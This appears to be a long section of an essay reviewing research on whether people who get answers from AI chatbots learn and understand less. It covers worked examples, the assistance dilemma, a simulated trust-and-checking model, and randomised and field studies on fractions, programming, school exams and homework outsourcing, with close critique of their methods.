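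Researchers also disagree about whether recall practice helps with complex material. In 2015 Tamara van Gog and Sweller argued that the testing effect shrinks or disappears when learners have to keep many connected ideas in mind. Jeffrey Karpicke and William Aue replied that the effect also occurs with complex material, and that van Gog and Sweller had left out studies showing this. The reasons behind an answer are usually connected ideas, so this dispute matters more here than findings about word lists.

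As learners gain experience, the advantage of worked examples fades and can reverse. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Worked Examples* (2001), Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues followed trade apprentices learning to program industrial control circuits. The apprentices learned more from worked examples at first, but once they knew more, they learned better by solving problems. The researchers' explanation of this expertise reversal effect is that experienced learners already have a method, so reading someone else's steps and matching them with what they know takes effort without teaching them anything.

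Cognitive load theory therefore supports giving answers in some forms and to some learners, but not others. A beginner who asks an AI for a full solution and studies each line is using a worked example, while one who copies only the result avoids the search but has no steps to study. An experienced person who could have found the solution themselves may learn less from being given it, even in full.

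### When to give help and when to hold it back

These findings create a problem for designers of teaching software, which Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the assistance dilemma in *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors* (2007). Cognitive Tutors are programs that follow a pupil's work step by step, point out errors and give hints on request. A hint saves time and may keep a pupil from floundering, but it may also spare the pupil thinking that they needed to practise. Without the hint, the pupil has a chance to work out the step but may get frustrated and waste time. Koedinger and Aleven called finding the right balance a fundamental open problem, because nobody could specify in advance how much help would be best for a given pupil and task.

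A rough rule is to show the steps to people who cannot yet make a sensible attempt and to let everyone else try first. The first half conflicts with Kapur's argument that withholding help at first can benefit students even when a teacher knows exactly what help they need, provided that the teacher later builds on their failure. The rule also requires someone to judge what the learner can do. A teacher can often do this, but people using an ordinary chatbot mostly decide for themselves when to ask for help. Trattner cites research on tutoring programs in which students who clicked through the hints until they reached the answer learned less.

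Trattner suggests also asking whether a learner can use the help without thinking about it. A learner can copy a verdict of "insufficient evidence" straight into the answer box, but has to follow up a hint such as "look at who took part in the trial" before it is any use.

### What people remember when a computer has it

People may also make less effort to remember things they expect to find again. In *Google Effects on Memory*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) had people type forty trivia statements into a computer, including one that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Some people believed the computer would save the statements, and others believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased recalled more of them afterwards. Asking people to remember the statements made no difference. In another experiment, the computer saved each statement in a named folder,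 and people recalled the folders better than the statements.

Attempts to replicate the paper by Sparrow and her co-authors have had mixed results. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including one from this paper. In the original, people who had just faced hard trivia questions were slow to name the colour of words such as "Google", supposedly because the questions had made them think of computers. The replication found no such effect. This failure does not bear directly on the paper's experiment with saved and erased statements. Schooler and Storm (2021) repeated that experiment and found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information if they thought the saving process was reliable.

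People thus seem to offload memory to a tool, but only when they trust it. The experiments used isolated facts that nobody had to understand, so they better explain why someone forgets an AI's answer than why someone never learned the reasons for it.

### A model of trust, checking and memory

Trattner's Verification Learning Theory, from October 2026, links what people learn to how much they trust an assistant. It concerns people who practise judging claims like the one about the sports drink. They see the evidence and the assistant's verdict, give their own judgement, and then read a correct explanation from a source other than the assistant.

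The first part of the model describes how reliable the assistant seems:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is how reliable people have heard the assistant is, n is the number of verdicts they have seen, and m is how many of those were right. The weight they give to what they heard, measured in verdicts, is κ. Suppose they have heard that the assistant is right 80 percent of the time (ρ₀ = 0.8) and give this the weight of ten verdicts (κ = 10). If they then see ten correct verdicts out of ten, perceived reliability rises to (8 + 10) / 20 = 0.9. If only eight of the ten are correct, it stays at 0.8.

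The more reliable the assistant seems, the less likely people are to check the evidence before they read the explanation. A check means trying to apply the relevant rule, for example by asking whether the people in the trial resemble the people in the claim. It counts even if the person gets it wrong. For an average person and claim, with settings from within the ranges that Trattner simulated, the chance of a check at perceived reliability r might be

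1 / (1 + e^(2 − 10(1 − r)))

Each check leaves a full memory trace of the rule, with a strength of 1. Reading the explanation without checking leaves a trace of strength ε, which Trattner assumes to be well below 1. If q is the chance of a check, the average strength is q + (1 − q)ε. The table shows this average for a small ε and a large one.

| What the person believes and has seen | Perceived reliability | Chance of a check | Average trace, ε = 0.15 | Average trace, ε = 0.9 |
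|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, no verdicts seen | 0.8 | 50% | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Right 80% of the time, ten correct verdicts seen | 0.9 | 27% | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Always right | 1.0 | 12% | 0.25 | 0.91 |

Memories fade, but they last longer when practice is spread over several sessions. The stronger a person's memory of a rule is months later, the more likely they are to recognise that it applies to a new claim.

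This leads Trattner to what he calls the accuracy paradox. An assistant that is always right, and that people believe is always right, may teach them least if they can finish the task by copying its verdict. He predicts that if two groups receive identical correct verdicts and explanations, but only one has heard that the assistant sometimes errs, that group will check more often and later judge new claims better. He expects the difference to disappear when the task itself requires a check, as the flip question about the sports drink does.

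So far Trattner has tested the model only by simulation. He ran it with 1,000 combinations of settings and tested the simulated people 90 days after practice. They checked 16 percent of claims when they believed the assistant was always right, and 57 percent when they knew it made mistakes. In the typical run, using the assistant that made mistakes raised their accuracy on the later test by 3.6 percentage points, and requiring them to check an always-right assistant raised it by 5.8 points. The model's assumptions determine the direction of these differences, so the simulation is not evidence that real people learn this way.

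The model is weakest for beginners. Research on worked examples suggests that they learn a good deal from studying a correct explanation, so for them ε may be large. Checking matters little when ε is large, as the last column of the table shows. In Trattner's simulations, the typical gains shrank to 0.2 points or less when ε was 0.9. In this model, much of the disagreement between Kapur and Sweller would be about the size of ε, which nobody has measured for judging evidence.

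Trattner also assumes that a check teaches the same amount whatever prompted it. Doubt might instead make people check more carefully, which would add to the benefit of an assistant that errs. Or people who have seen errors might pay less attention to later explanations. When Trattner assumed they took in only half as much, the assistant that erred taught less in 24 percent of the simulated settings than the one that was always right. He also predicts that a warning makes no difference once a task requires the check. He calculates that an experiment testing this would need about 530 people per group to rule out an effect of two percentage points.

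## Do people given AI answers understand less once the AI is gone?

Several teams have tested real people instead of simulated ones, with a simpler design than Trattner proposes. They let one group do some tasks with an AI assistant, take the assistant away, and soon afterwards give everyone the same test. In most of these experiments, people who had used an ordinary chatbot did worse than people who had not. They may have scored lower because they understood less, or because they had less practice, copied the chatbot's mistakes, or stopped trying.

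### Fractions, with the solutions supplied

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, from simple ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 to harder ones such as ((1/2 + 1/3) × 3/4) ÷ 2/5. For the first 12 problems, about half had a sidebar chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. Then the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

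The group that had used the chatbot solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent for the control group, who had worked alone throughout. The difference is 0.45 standard deviations, which is large for a 13-minute session.

Much of the gap between the groups may come from whom the researchers excluded. They wanted to study people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This rule worked as intended in the control group, but people in the AI group who could not add fractions could still pass by copying the chatbot's answers. As a result, the researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26 percent) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3 percent).

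A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Random assignment should have put about the same share of weak or careless participants in each group. If so, the AI group kept about 44 people of a kind that the researchers had removed from the control group. Suppose those 44 solved none of the last three problems. The other 141 people in the AI group must then have averaged

(0.57 × 185) / 141 ≈ 0.75

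which is as good as the control group's 0.74. The 44 probably solved a few problems between them, so some of the gap may be real, but the first experiment can't show how much.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 new people. This time everyone began with three easy problems and no help, so nobody could use a chatbot to pass. The researchers excluded those who solved none of the three, who made up 12 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that both groups had already seen, and removed it when the AI group lost the chatbot. Without this change, the AI group might have done worse simply because something had vanished from the screen.

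The AI group now solved 71 percent of the three test problems and the control group 77 percent. The difference was 0.20 SD, less than half as large as before, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.36. Among people who had solved all three easy problems at the start, the scores were 78 and 85 percent. So people who had correct answers on request probably did a little worse afterwards.

The AI group may have done worse because they missed practice, rather than because the chatbot took away a skill they already had. The control group did slightly better on the test than on the easy problems at the start, although the test was harder, which suggests that practice had helped them. They had worked through 11 problems in between, and the screen showed them the solution whenever they got one wrong. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was also among the problems they had practised.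 Many people in the AI group missed this practice because they copied the answers. The test also required only calculations, and a person can divide by a fraction correctly by turning it upside down and multiplying without knowing why that works.

### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the chatbot. The table compares them with the control group.

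| Group | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Had the chatbot but said they did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Used it mainly for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Used it mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |

These results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for explanations is harmless, because people chose how to use the chatbot. The 37 people in the second row worked alone, as the control group did, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the problems. They can't have learned fractions from a chatbot they ignored, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The three easy problems at the start had not revealed this, as the groups' scores on them did not differ significantly. A similar hidden difference could explain why people who asked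 for answers did badly. Only the comparison between the whole AI group and the whole control group rests on random assignment, and Liu and colleagues caution that the comparison by type of use is not necessarily causal.

To find out whether chance or choice is responsible, an experimenter would have to decide who gets answers and who gets hints, as two of the classroom trials described below did.

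### Reading, and giving up

In their third experiment, Liu and colleagues gave 201 people practice questions for the SAT, an American college admission test. Each question paired two short texts and asked how the second text's author would respond to the first. In one question, an analyst predicts that a new bus lane will slow most commuters in its first year, while two economists argue that such lanes pay off over several years. The right answer is that the economists would ask whether the delays last. Participants answered five questions with or without a chatbot, then three more without one. On those three, the AI group got 76 percent right and the control group 89 percent, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

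This is closer to a test of reasons, because people had to work out what one argument implied about another. The result shows that they read less well, or less carefully, straight after a few minutes of reading with help. It can't show that they failed to understand what the AI had told them, because the test texts were new and the chatbot had said nothing about them. The help is also less certain to have been correct, since the researchers describe giving the chatbot solutions only for the fraction problems.

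Carelessness or discouragement may explain a good part of all three results. The researchers counted skipped problems as unsolved, and people who had lost the chatbot skipped more. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 17 percentage points fewer problems and skipped 9 points more. The figures were 6 and 3 in the second experiment, and 13 and 7 in the third. Each time, the extra skipping was about half the size of the gap in problems solved, although the extra skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance. Some people who skipped a problem would have got it wrong anyway, so skipping may explain less than half of the gap.

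Liu and colleagues think that getting answers in seconds changes how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone then feels like more effort than before. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Neither explanation requires people to understand less. Someone who understands fractions may still skip the last three problems of an online survey that pays the same either way. A bonus for each correct answer would have helped to distinguish weaker understanding from lower motivation.

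### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Students in school have more reason to care about a test. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others with GPT Tutor, which gave hints and had instructions meant to protect learning. A control group used neither.

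Both chatbots improved practice scores, GPT Base by 48 percent and GPT Tutor by 127 percent. Students then took an exam without AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work, those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while those who had practised with GPT Tutor scored about the same as the control group. These percentages are relative to the control group's score, so if that group had averaged 60 marks, the GPT Base students would have averaged about 50.

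Many students simply asked GPT Base for the answer, and the answers were often wrong. GPT Base solved only about half of the problems correctly, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. It made arithmetic errors 8 percent of the time and used a wrong method 42 percent of the time. A student who carefully studied a solution with a wrong method could have learned that method and used it in the exam, and might have done worse than a student who copied the result without reading the solution. The 17 percent loss therefore combines the effect of not working problems out with the effect of bad teaching, and the two can't be separated using the exam scores alone.

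The GPT Tutor results don't settle the question either. The researchers had given GPT Tutor the correct solutions, so it differed from GPT Base in accuracy as well as in giving hints. Either difference could have prevented the loss. The researchers could have separated the two by testing a third chatbot that gave full, correct solutions. If its users had done as badly as the GPT Base students, GPT Base's errors would not have explained the loss.

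### The same model, told to hold back

*Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (2026), a working paper by Li, Liu and Ye, reports a randomised trial that came closer to isolating the effect of withholding the answer. The trial involved 583 students on 12 university courses in data analysis. *The Answer Machine*, an online review of the paper, gives the main figures. One group practised with a search engine and another with ordinary ChatGPT. A third used the same model with about 200 words of extra instructions to break each problem down, provide the background the student needed, and never state the final answer.

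During practice, students with ordinary ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher than students with the search engine. In the exam, which they took on paper without any tools, they scored 4.18 points lower. The gap was 7.7 points on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Students whose chatbot withheld the answer scored 9.23 points higher than the search group in the exam, and 13.41 points higher than students with ordinary ChatGPT.

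A difference in accuracy is a less likely explanation here than in the Turkish trial, because both chatbots ran on the same model and neither had correct solutions that the other lacked. It is still possible, because a chatbot that never states its final answer can't get that answer wrong in front of the student. *The Answer Machine* gives no figure for how often ChatGPT was right. It also misnames the paper's authors in its main text, which is a reason to treat its finer details with some caution.

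The instructions changed several things at once. Students whose chatbot withheld the answer also got background and a breakdown of the problem, and they spent about half a minute longer on each problem. As with Chi's pupils who explained a text about the heart, some of the gain may come from the extra time. The review cites evidence against this. Students whose chatbot withheld the answer did better in the exam if they had practised for longer, but extra time made no detectable difference for users of ordinary ChatGPT. However, students decided how long to practise, so the link may reflect keener students spending longer when they had something to work on.

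Students who already knew more about the course gained more from the chatbot that held back answers. This agrees with the research on worked examples, since a hint is little help to a student who can't use it to take the next step.

Some trials find no loss from ordinary chatbots, or no gain from guided ones. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by Contractor and Reyes, summarises one experiment that paid students for their results on an unaided 15-question exam. Students who had been given unrestricted AI scored 0.04 SD above the control group and those who had been given guided AI scored 0.12 SD below it, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. In another experiment it summarises, students who had used ChatGPT scored 0.40 SD higher on an unaided orthopaedics exam.

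### Programmers learning a new library

Most of these exams measured whether students could solve problems of a kind they had practised. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tried to measure something closer to understanding. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that keep several jobs going at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years.

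The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In the first, they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. In the second, they wrote code that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete, correct solution to either task on request.

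Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The group that had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, a difference of 0.74 SD. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The assistant's users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. All of them completed the second task, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

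The quiz had conceptual questions about the principles behind Trio, code-reading questions about what a piece of code does, and debugging questions about finding and diagnosing errors. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because they didn't want to penalise syntax slips that anyone could fix with a quick search. People who had used the assistant trailed the other group most on debugging. The gap was smallest on code reading, perhaps because both groups had read plenty of code during the tasks. The researchers had not planned this breakdown, and each category had only a few questions, so the order could change in a larger study.

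Debugging is a good test of whether someone grasps the reasons, because a person who knows only that a program works can't tell why a slightly different one fails. Shen and Tamkin think the control group got better at debugging by making mistakes. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of these errors were typing slips, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, a programmer who wants Trio to run a function called `tick` has to pass it the function itself, `tick`, so that Trio can start it at the right moment. A newcomer may write `tick()`, which calls the function first and passes Trio the result, and Python then reports an error. To fix it, the programmer has to learn that Trio is supposed to start the function, which someone who pastes in working code doesn't have to work out.

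The explanation resembles Kapur's account of productive failure, except that no teacher explained the correct solution afterwards. The programmers had to learn it from the instructions, the web and their own fixes. But the researchers didn't assign people to make errors, so they haven't shown that the errors caused the better scores.

They also watched screen recordings of the assistant's users and sorted them by how they had worked.

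| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
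| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The two people in the first row got the answer before trying to find it, yet still did better than the average programmer without AI. If that result held up, it would suggest that being given answers does little harm to people who go on to question them. But two people are too few to support a conclusion, and they may have been unusually good or curious. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says in its summary of the study that comparing the patterns does not establish cause. The last row has the same weakness, since people who kept asking for repairs may already have been struggling.

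People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as people who pasted it. This is consistent with the generation effect, because copying a program doesn't require producing the idea behind it.

The experiment's conditions encouraged shortcuts. Shen and Tamkin asked participants to work as fast as they could and paid everyone the same fee. Participants knew there would be a quiz, according to Anthropic, but their jobs didn't depend on learning Trio. A programmer who expected to use the library for years might have read the assistant's code more carefully. But employers also reward speed, and newer coding agents do more of the work than the chat assistant in this experiment did, so the loss of understanding could be larger in practice.

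Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping their control group away from AI. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, despite explicit warnings. They then moved to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also recruited people online, but they mostly relied on asking them not to use other tools, and required answers in fractions to discourage calculators. If some of their control group used AI during practice, the real effect of the chatbot is probably larger than they measured, but if those people kept using it in the test, the effect is probably smaller.

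### When both groups see the same facts

People often use AI to read up on a subject, with no exercise to complete. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes seven experiments that Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran with 10,462 people. In a typical experiment, people learned about a topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, either by using ChatGPT or by following links from an ordinary web search. They then wrote advice on the topic for a friend.

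People who had used ChatGPT wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. Readers, who didn't know how each writer had learned about the topic, found the ChatGPT users' advice less helpful and were less willing to follow it.

To check whether ChatGPT had given its users less information, Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same facts, either as a summary or as a set of web pages. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some read its AI-written overview while others used the standard links. In both experiments, the people who read summaries still wrote thinner advice. Errors in the AI's answers could explain the Turkish trial's result but not this one, at least where the facts were identical.

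Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who follow links have to decide what matters, interpret it and put it together, whereas a summary does this for them. This is the generation effect on a larger scale. The explanation also fits another of their results, that when a chatbot linked to its sources, people had little interest in opening the links once they had its summary.

Writing advice is a reasonable test of whether people can put something in their own words, one of the abilities on Alison Hills's list, but it doesn't reliably show how much they know. The people who had used ChatGPT also put less effort into the writing, so they may have known more than they wrote. A longer list of tips also doesn't show a better grasp of reasons. To test that, the researchers could have asked why a gardener should thin out seedlings, or what to change in a garden with poor drainage.

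*Learning by Chatting* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) tested knowledge more directly. People spent eight days learning about a subject with either ChatGPT or Google, keeping a diary of what they did, and then took a test. The ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 and the Google group 12.86. The difference is in the same direction as Melumad and Yun's, but it was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

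### Skill, reasons and correct answers

The experiments tested different things, and the AI was right in only some of them. The table compares the results of people who had an ordinary chatbot or a summary with those of people who did not.

| Experiment | What people had to do without AI | Was the AI correct? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | Calculate with fractions | Yes, it had the solutions | 71% against 77% |
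| Liu and colleagues, reading | Follow arguments in new texts | No figure given | 76% against 89% |
| Bastani and colleagues | Solve school mathematics problems | About half the time | 17% worse |
| Li, Liu and Ye, as reported in *The Answer Machine* | Answer exam questions in data analysis | No figure given | 4.18 points lower than with search |
| Shen and Tamkin | Answer conceptual questions, read code, diagnose errors | It could write correct code for both tasks | 50% against 67% |
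| Melumad and Yun | Advise a friend in their own words | Same facts for both groups in some experiments | Shorter, more generic advice |

The fractions experiment is the clearest evidence that people can do worse after getting correct answers, but the loss was small. It measured a skill that most participants had learned as children, and their willingness to use it. The two classroom trials also mainly measured skill. An exam in mathematics or data analysis requires some understanding, especially when the problems are new, but students can get through much of it by applying memorised methods.

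Only the programmers' quiz and the advice to a friend come close to measuring whether people grasp reasons, and in both the AI's information was mostly or entirely sound. The quiz is the better measure, because explaining why a program fails shows more understanding than listing tips, but it is also the smallest of the main experiments. The advice experiments have thousands of participants, but it is hard to tell from them whether people knew less or only wrote less. Because these weaknesses are so different, flaws in design are unlikely to explain both results. It seems fair to conclude that people who get correct answers from AI often understand less than they would have by working through the material. The size of that loss is much less certain. The gap of 0.74 SD came from people in a hurry, and the pilot study just before it found a gap of 1.7 SD among 20 people, so early estimates can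 shrink a lot.

All of these researchers compared people who had an AI with people who didn't, such as those who used a search engine or worked alone. None of them varied only whether people got the answer before or after trying the problem themselves. The Trio tasks would suit such an experiment. Every programmer could receive the same working code and the same explanation of why it works, half at the start and half after trying for 15 minutes, and then answer the debugging questions. A few hundred programmers would be enough to detect a difference half as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found.

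## Does the loss last, and does it appear in schools and workplaces?

Most of these experiments tested people soon after they had used AI, and the gap could close or widen later. It may also not appear at all. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students did better on an unaided test after using AI and were still ahead a week later. A few studies cover longer periods or more ordinary settings, but most of them don't assign AI use at random, which makes it harder to show that AI caused the difference.

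### A surprise test after 45 days

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, also assigned students at random but waited longer to test them. He gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, and the others could use course notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary web searches. About 45 days later, he invited everyone to a session without saying what it was for and gave them a supervised test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5 percent right and the other group 68.5 percent, a difference of 0.68 SD, with a margin of error from 0.24 to 1.12.

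Students had to apply a concept to a new situation or choose between plausible alternatives, so the test measured more than memory for definitions. But each student had prepared only one topic and the test covered every topic, so many questions were probably about topics a student had only heard classmates present.

Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, with 17 dropping out of the ChatGPT group and 18 out of the other. Barcaui reports that those who dropped out resembled those who stayed in age, gender and initial knowledge, but they may have differed in ways he didn't measure, such as motivation. He also didn't check whether the group without ChatGPT avoided AI. If some of them used it, the real effect may be larger than 11 points.

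The trial can't show that ChatGPT users forgot faster, because nobody took a test at the start of the 45 days. Barcaui's graph of forgetting puts both groups at 100 percent on the first day by assumption. The ChatGPT users may have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate as the other group.

The ChatGPT group reported spending less time studying, 3.2 hours against 5.8. Barcaui estimates that the gap would have been 6.5 points if both groups had studied equally long, and concludes that the shorter study time explains only part of the harm. But his figures are inconsistent. The adjustment he used should move the two groups' averages by almost equal amounts in opposite directions, but his adjusted averages move by 1.0 and 3.5 points. He also gives a test statistic of 4.92 for the difference in study time, while the averages and standard deviations beside it imply about 10.9. So it is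 unclear how much of the loss came from studying less and how much from studying differently. The 11-point gap doesn't depend on the adjustment, and it is more useful to a student deciding whether to use ChatGPT, because saving time is a major reason people use it.

### Problems a chatbot can solve and problems it can't

Barcaui told students which tools to use, but *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) studied students outside an experiment. It used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem has nothing to paste because the student must read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using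 chatbots, their work on word problems should have changed more than their work on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Over eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems, while time spent on graph problems stayed steady. The relative fall was 31.3 percent among high-school students and 9 percent among middle-school students. There was no detectable change among fifth-graders, who probably have less freedom to use AI. Rismanchian told FutureEd, an education think tank, that students who use AI as a tutor should spend longer on each problem, so the shorter times suggest that students are using it for answers.

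To find out whether students also learned less, Rismanchian and colleagues used a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Students usually take it once at home, practise on the platform, and then take it again, with or without supervision. The program normally chooses questions to suit the student, but it picks one in 30 at random. The researchers used only the random questions, so that changes in how the program chose the others couldn't distort the results.

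They measured success in odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and assumed that the odds for word problems changed by a constant factor each quarter relative to graph problems. After *n* quarters, the odds have been multiplied by

e^(βn)

In supervised tests, students' odds of solving a word problem fell by 25 percent over eleven quarters (β = −0.026 per quarter). In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent (β = +0.056). If students had previously solved 60 percent of the problems, these changes would take them to about 53 percent under supervision and 74 percent without it.

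The opposite directions matter because most other explanations predict the same direction in both settings. The table shows what several explanations predict for word problems relative to graph problems.

| Explanation | Supervised test | Unsupervised test |
|---|---|---|
| The pandemic left students weaker at word problems | Worse | Worse |
| The word problems became easier | Better | Better |
| Students used AI during tests but not while studying | No change | Better |
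| Students used AI while studying and during tests | Worse | Better |
| The pandemic left students weaker, and they used AI during tests | Worse | Better |

Rismanchian and colleagues found worse results under supervision and better results without it, which rules out the first three explanations but not the last. The rise in unsupervised scores is good evidence that students used AI during those tests, but it doesn't explain why supervised scores fell. Pandemic losses could explain that fall if they were worse for word problems than for graph problems and kept growing for years after schools reopened. That seems less likely than the AI explanation, especially as students were rushing through word problems when they studied. But the test records begin in the third quarter of 2020, when the pandemic had already disrupted schools, so there are no pre-pandemic results for comparison.

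The supervised result also comes from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be from 2 to 44 percent. The students who rushed through word problems in their courses weren't necessarily the ones who took the placement test. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

### Students in one Chinese county

A study that follows the same students before and after they start using AI avoids some of these problems. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) tracked 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90 percent of those enrolled in one county in central China. The local education bureau supplied their homework and exam scores, and an online system recorded how long each homework assignment took. In a survey in June 2025, about 80 percent said they had used generative AI and gave the month they started.

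The researchers compared the change among students who started using AI with the change among students who never did. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

effect = (users' average after − users' average before) − (never-users' average after − never-users' average before)

Students who started using AI took about 64 minutes on a homework assignment before they started and about 45 minutes six months after. Students who never used AI took 64 minutes throughout. The effect is (45 − 64) − (64 − 64) = −19 minutes. Subtracting the change among students who never used AI removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a harder exam or a curriculum change. The comparison of word problems with graph problems in ALEKS follows the same logic.

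| Outcome | When measured | Estimated effect of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | 6 to 10 months after starting | 18% higher |
| Time per homework assignment | 6 to 10 months after starting | 19 minutes less |
| Monthly closed-book exams | 6 to 10 months after starting | 20% lower |
| High-school entrance exam | At least two years after starting | 24% lower |
| College entrance exam | At least two years after starting | 18% lower |

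The monthly exams covered recent lessons and often resembled the homework. The entrance exams come closer to testing transfer, because a question may combine algebra and geometry without indicating which method to use. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the losses on the entrance exams took longer to appear because students who had only recently started using AI had learned the earlier material without it. Entrance-exam scores were about 7 percent lower across all AI users, regardless of when they started.

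Difference-in-differences gives the right answer only if users' scores would have followed the same path as never-users' scores had the users not started using AI. Up to the month they started, the two groups' exam scores did move together, differing by only about 0.2 percent. But a change in a student's life that same month could have led to both the AI use and the worse exam results. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, an economist who runs the Bank's Human Capital Project, gives the example of parents leaving to find work elsewhere. Strömberg and colleagues reply that a fall of 20 percent within six months is extremely rare among students who don't use AI, and that they found only five cases. Demombynes accepts that such shocks can't explain the whole result but thinks they may explain a small part of it.

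Students also had to remember when they had started using AI, in some cases more than two years earlier. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for each AI tool, but nobody checked that they did. If students had given dates that were too late, their scores should have begun to fall before the reported start, and they didn't. Dates that were too early would make the loss seem to build up more slowly than it did, and the researchers accept that this may partly explain why the loss took six months to build up. Neither argument rules out the possibility that students let their marks influence their memory, for example by assuming they must have started using AI around the time their marks fell.

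The loss measured in early 2023 is hard to reconcile with the dates students reported. Five months after starting, it was about 25 percent, larger than it was later on. The students behind the earliest of these estimates said they had started in September or October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers describe the tools available then as limited, and Doubao, one of the students' favourites, didn't launch until August 2023. If these students really started later than they said, they should have lost little by early 2023. Either way, the method seems to have found a large loss where AI could hardly have caused one. Few students gave such early dates, and the estimates for monthly exams also draw on many who started later. But the two-year losses on the entrance exams come entirely from students who said they had started by June 2023, when AI use was still rare in the county, so those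 two figures deserve less trust.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD, which Demombynes calls extraordinarily large for education research. Part of this comes from averaging each student's marks over seven to nine subjects, which reduces the spread between students, so the same fall amounts to more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the fall was 22 percent, or 0.84 SD, which is still large. The time students saved on homework was only 5 to 6 percent of their weekly study time. For this to lower their exam scores by a fifth, students would have to learn far more per hour from homework than from other study, or use AI for much more than the homework the system recorded. Strömberg and colleagues think both are likely, and add that students who skip practice may get less out of later lessons.

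### Who lost most

The losses were concentrated among students who seemed to be handing their homework to AI. Students who didn't use AI almost always took at least 50 minutes on an assignment, but 81 percent of those who had used it for more than five months finished in less than 50. These students got very high homework marks and did very badly in exams. The researchers call this homework outsourcing, though they inferred it from the times and marks without seeing what anyone had typed into a chatbot. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading Chinese models had answered about 90 percent of ordinary school questions correctly, so most of the answers these students copied were probably right.

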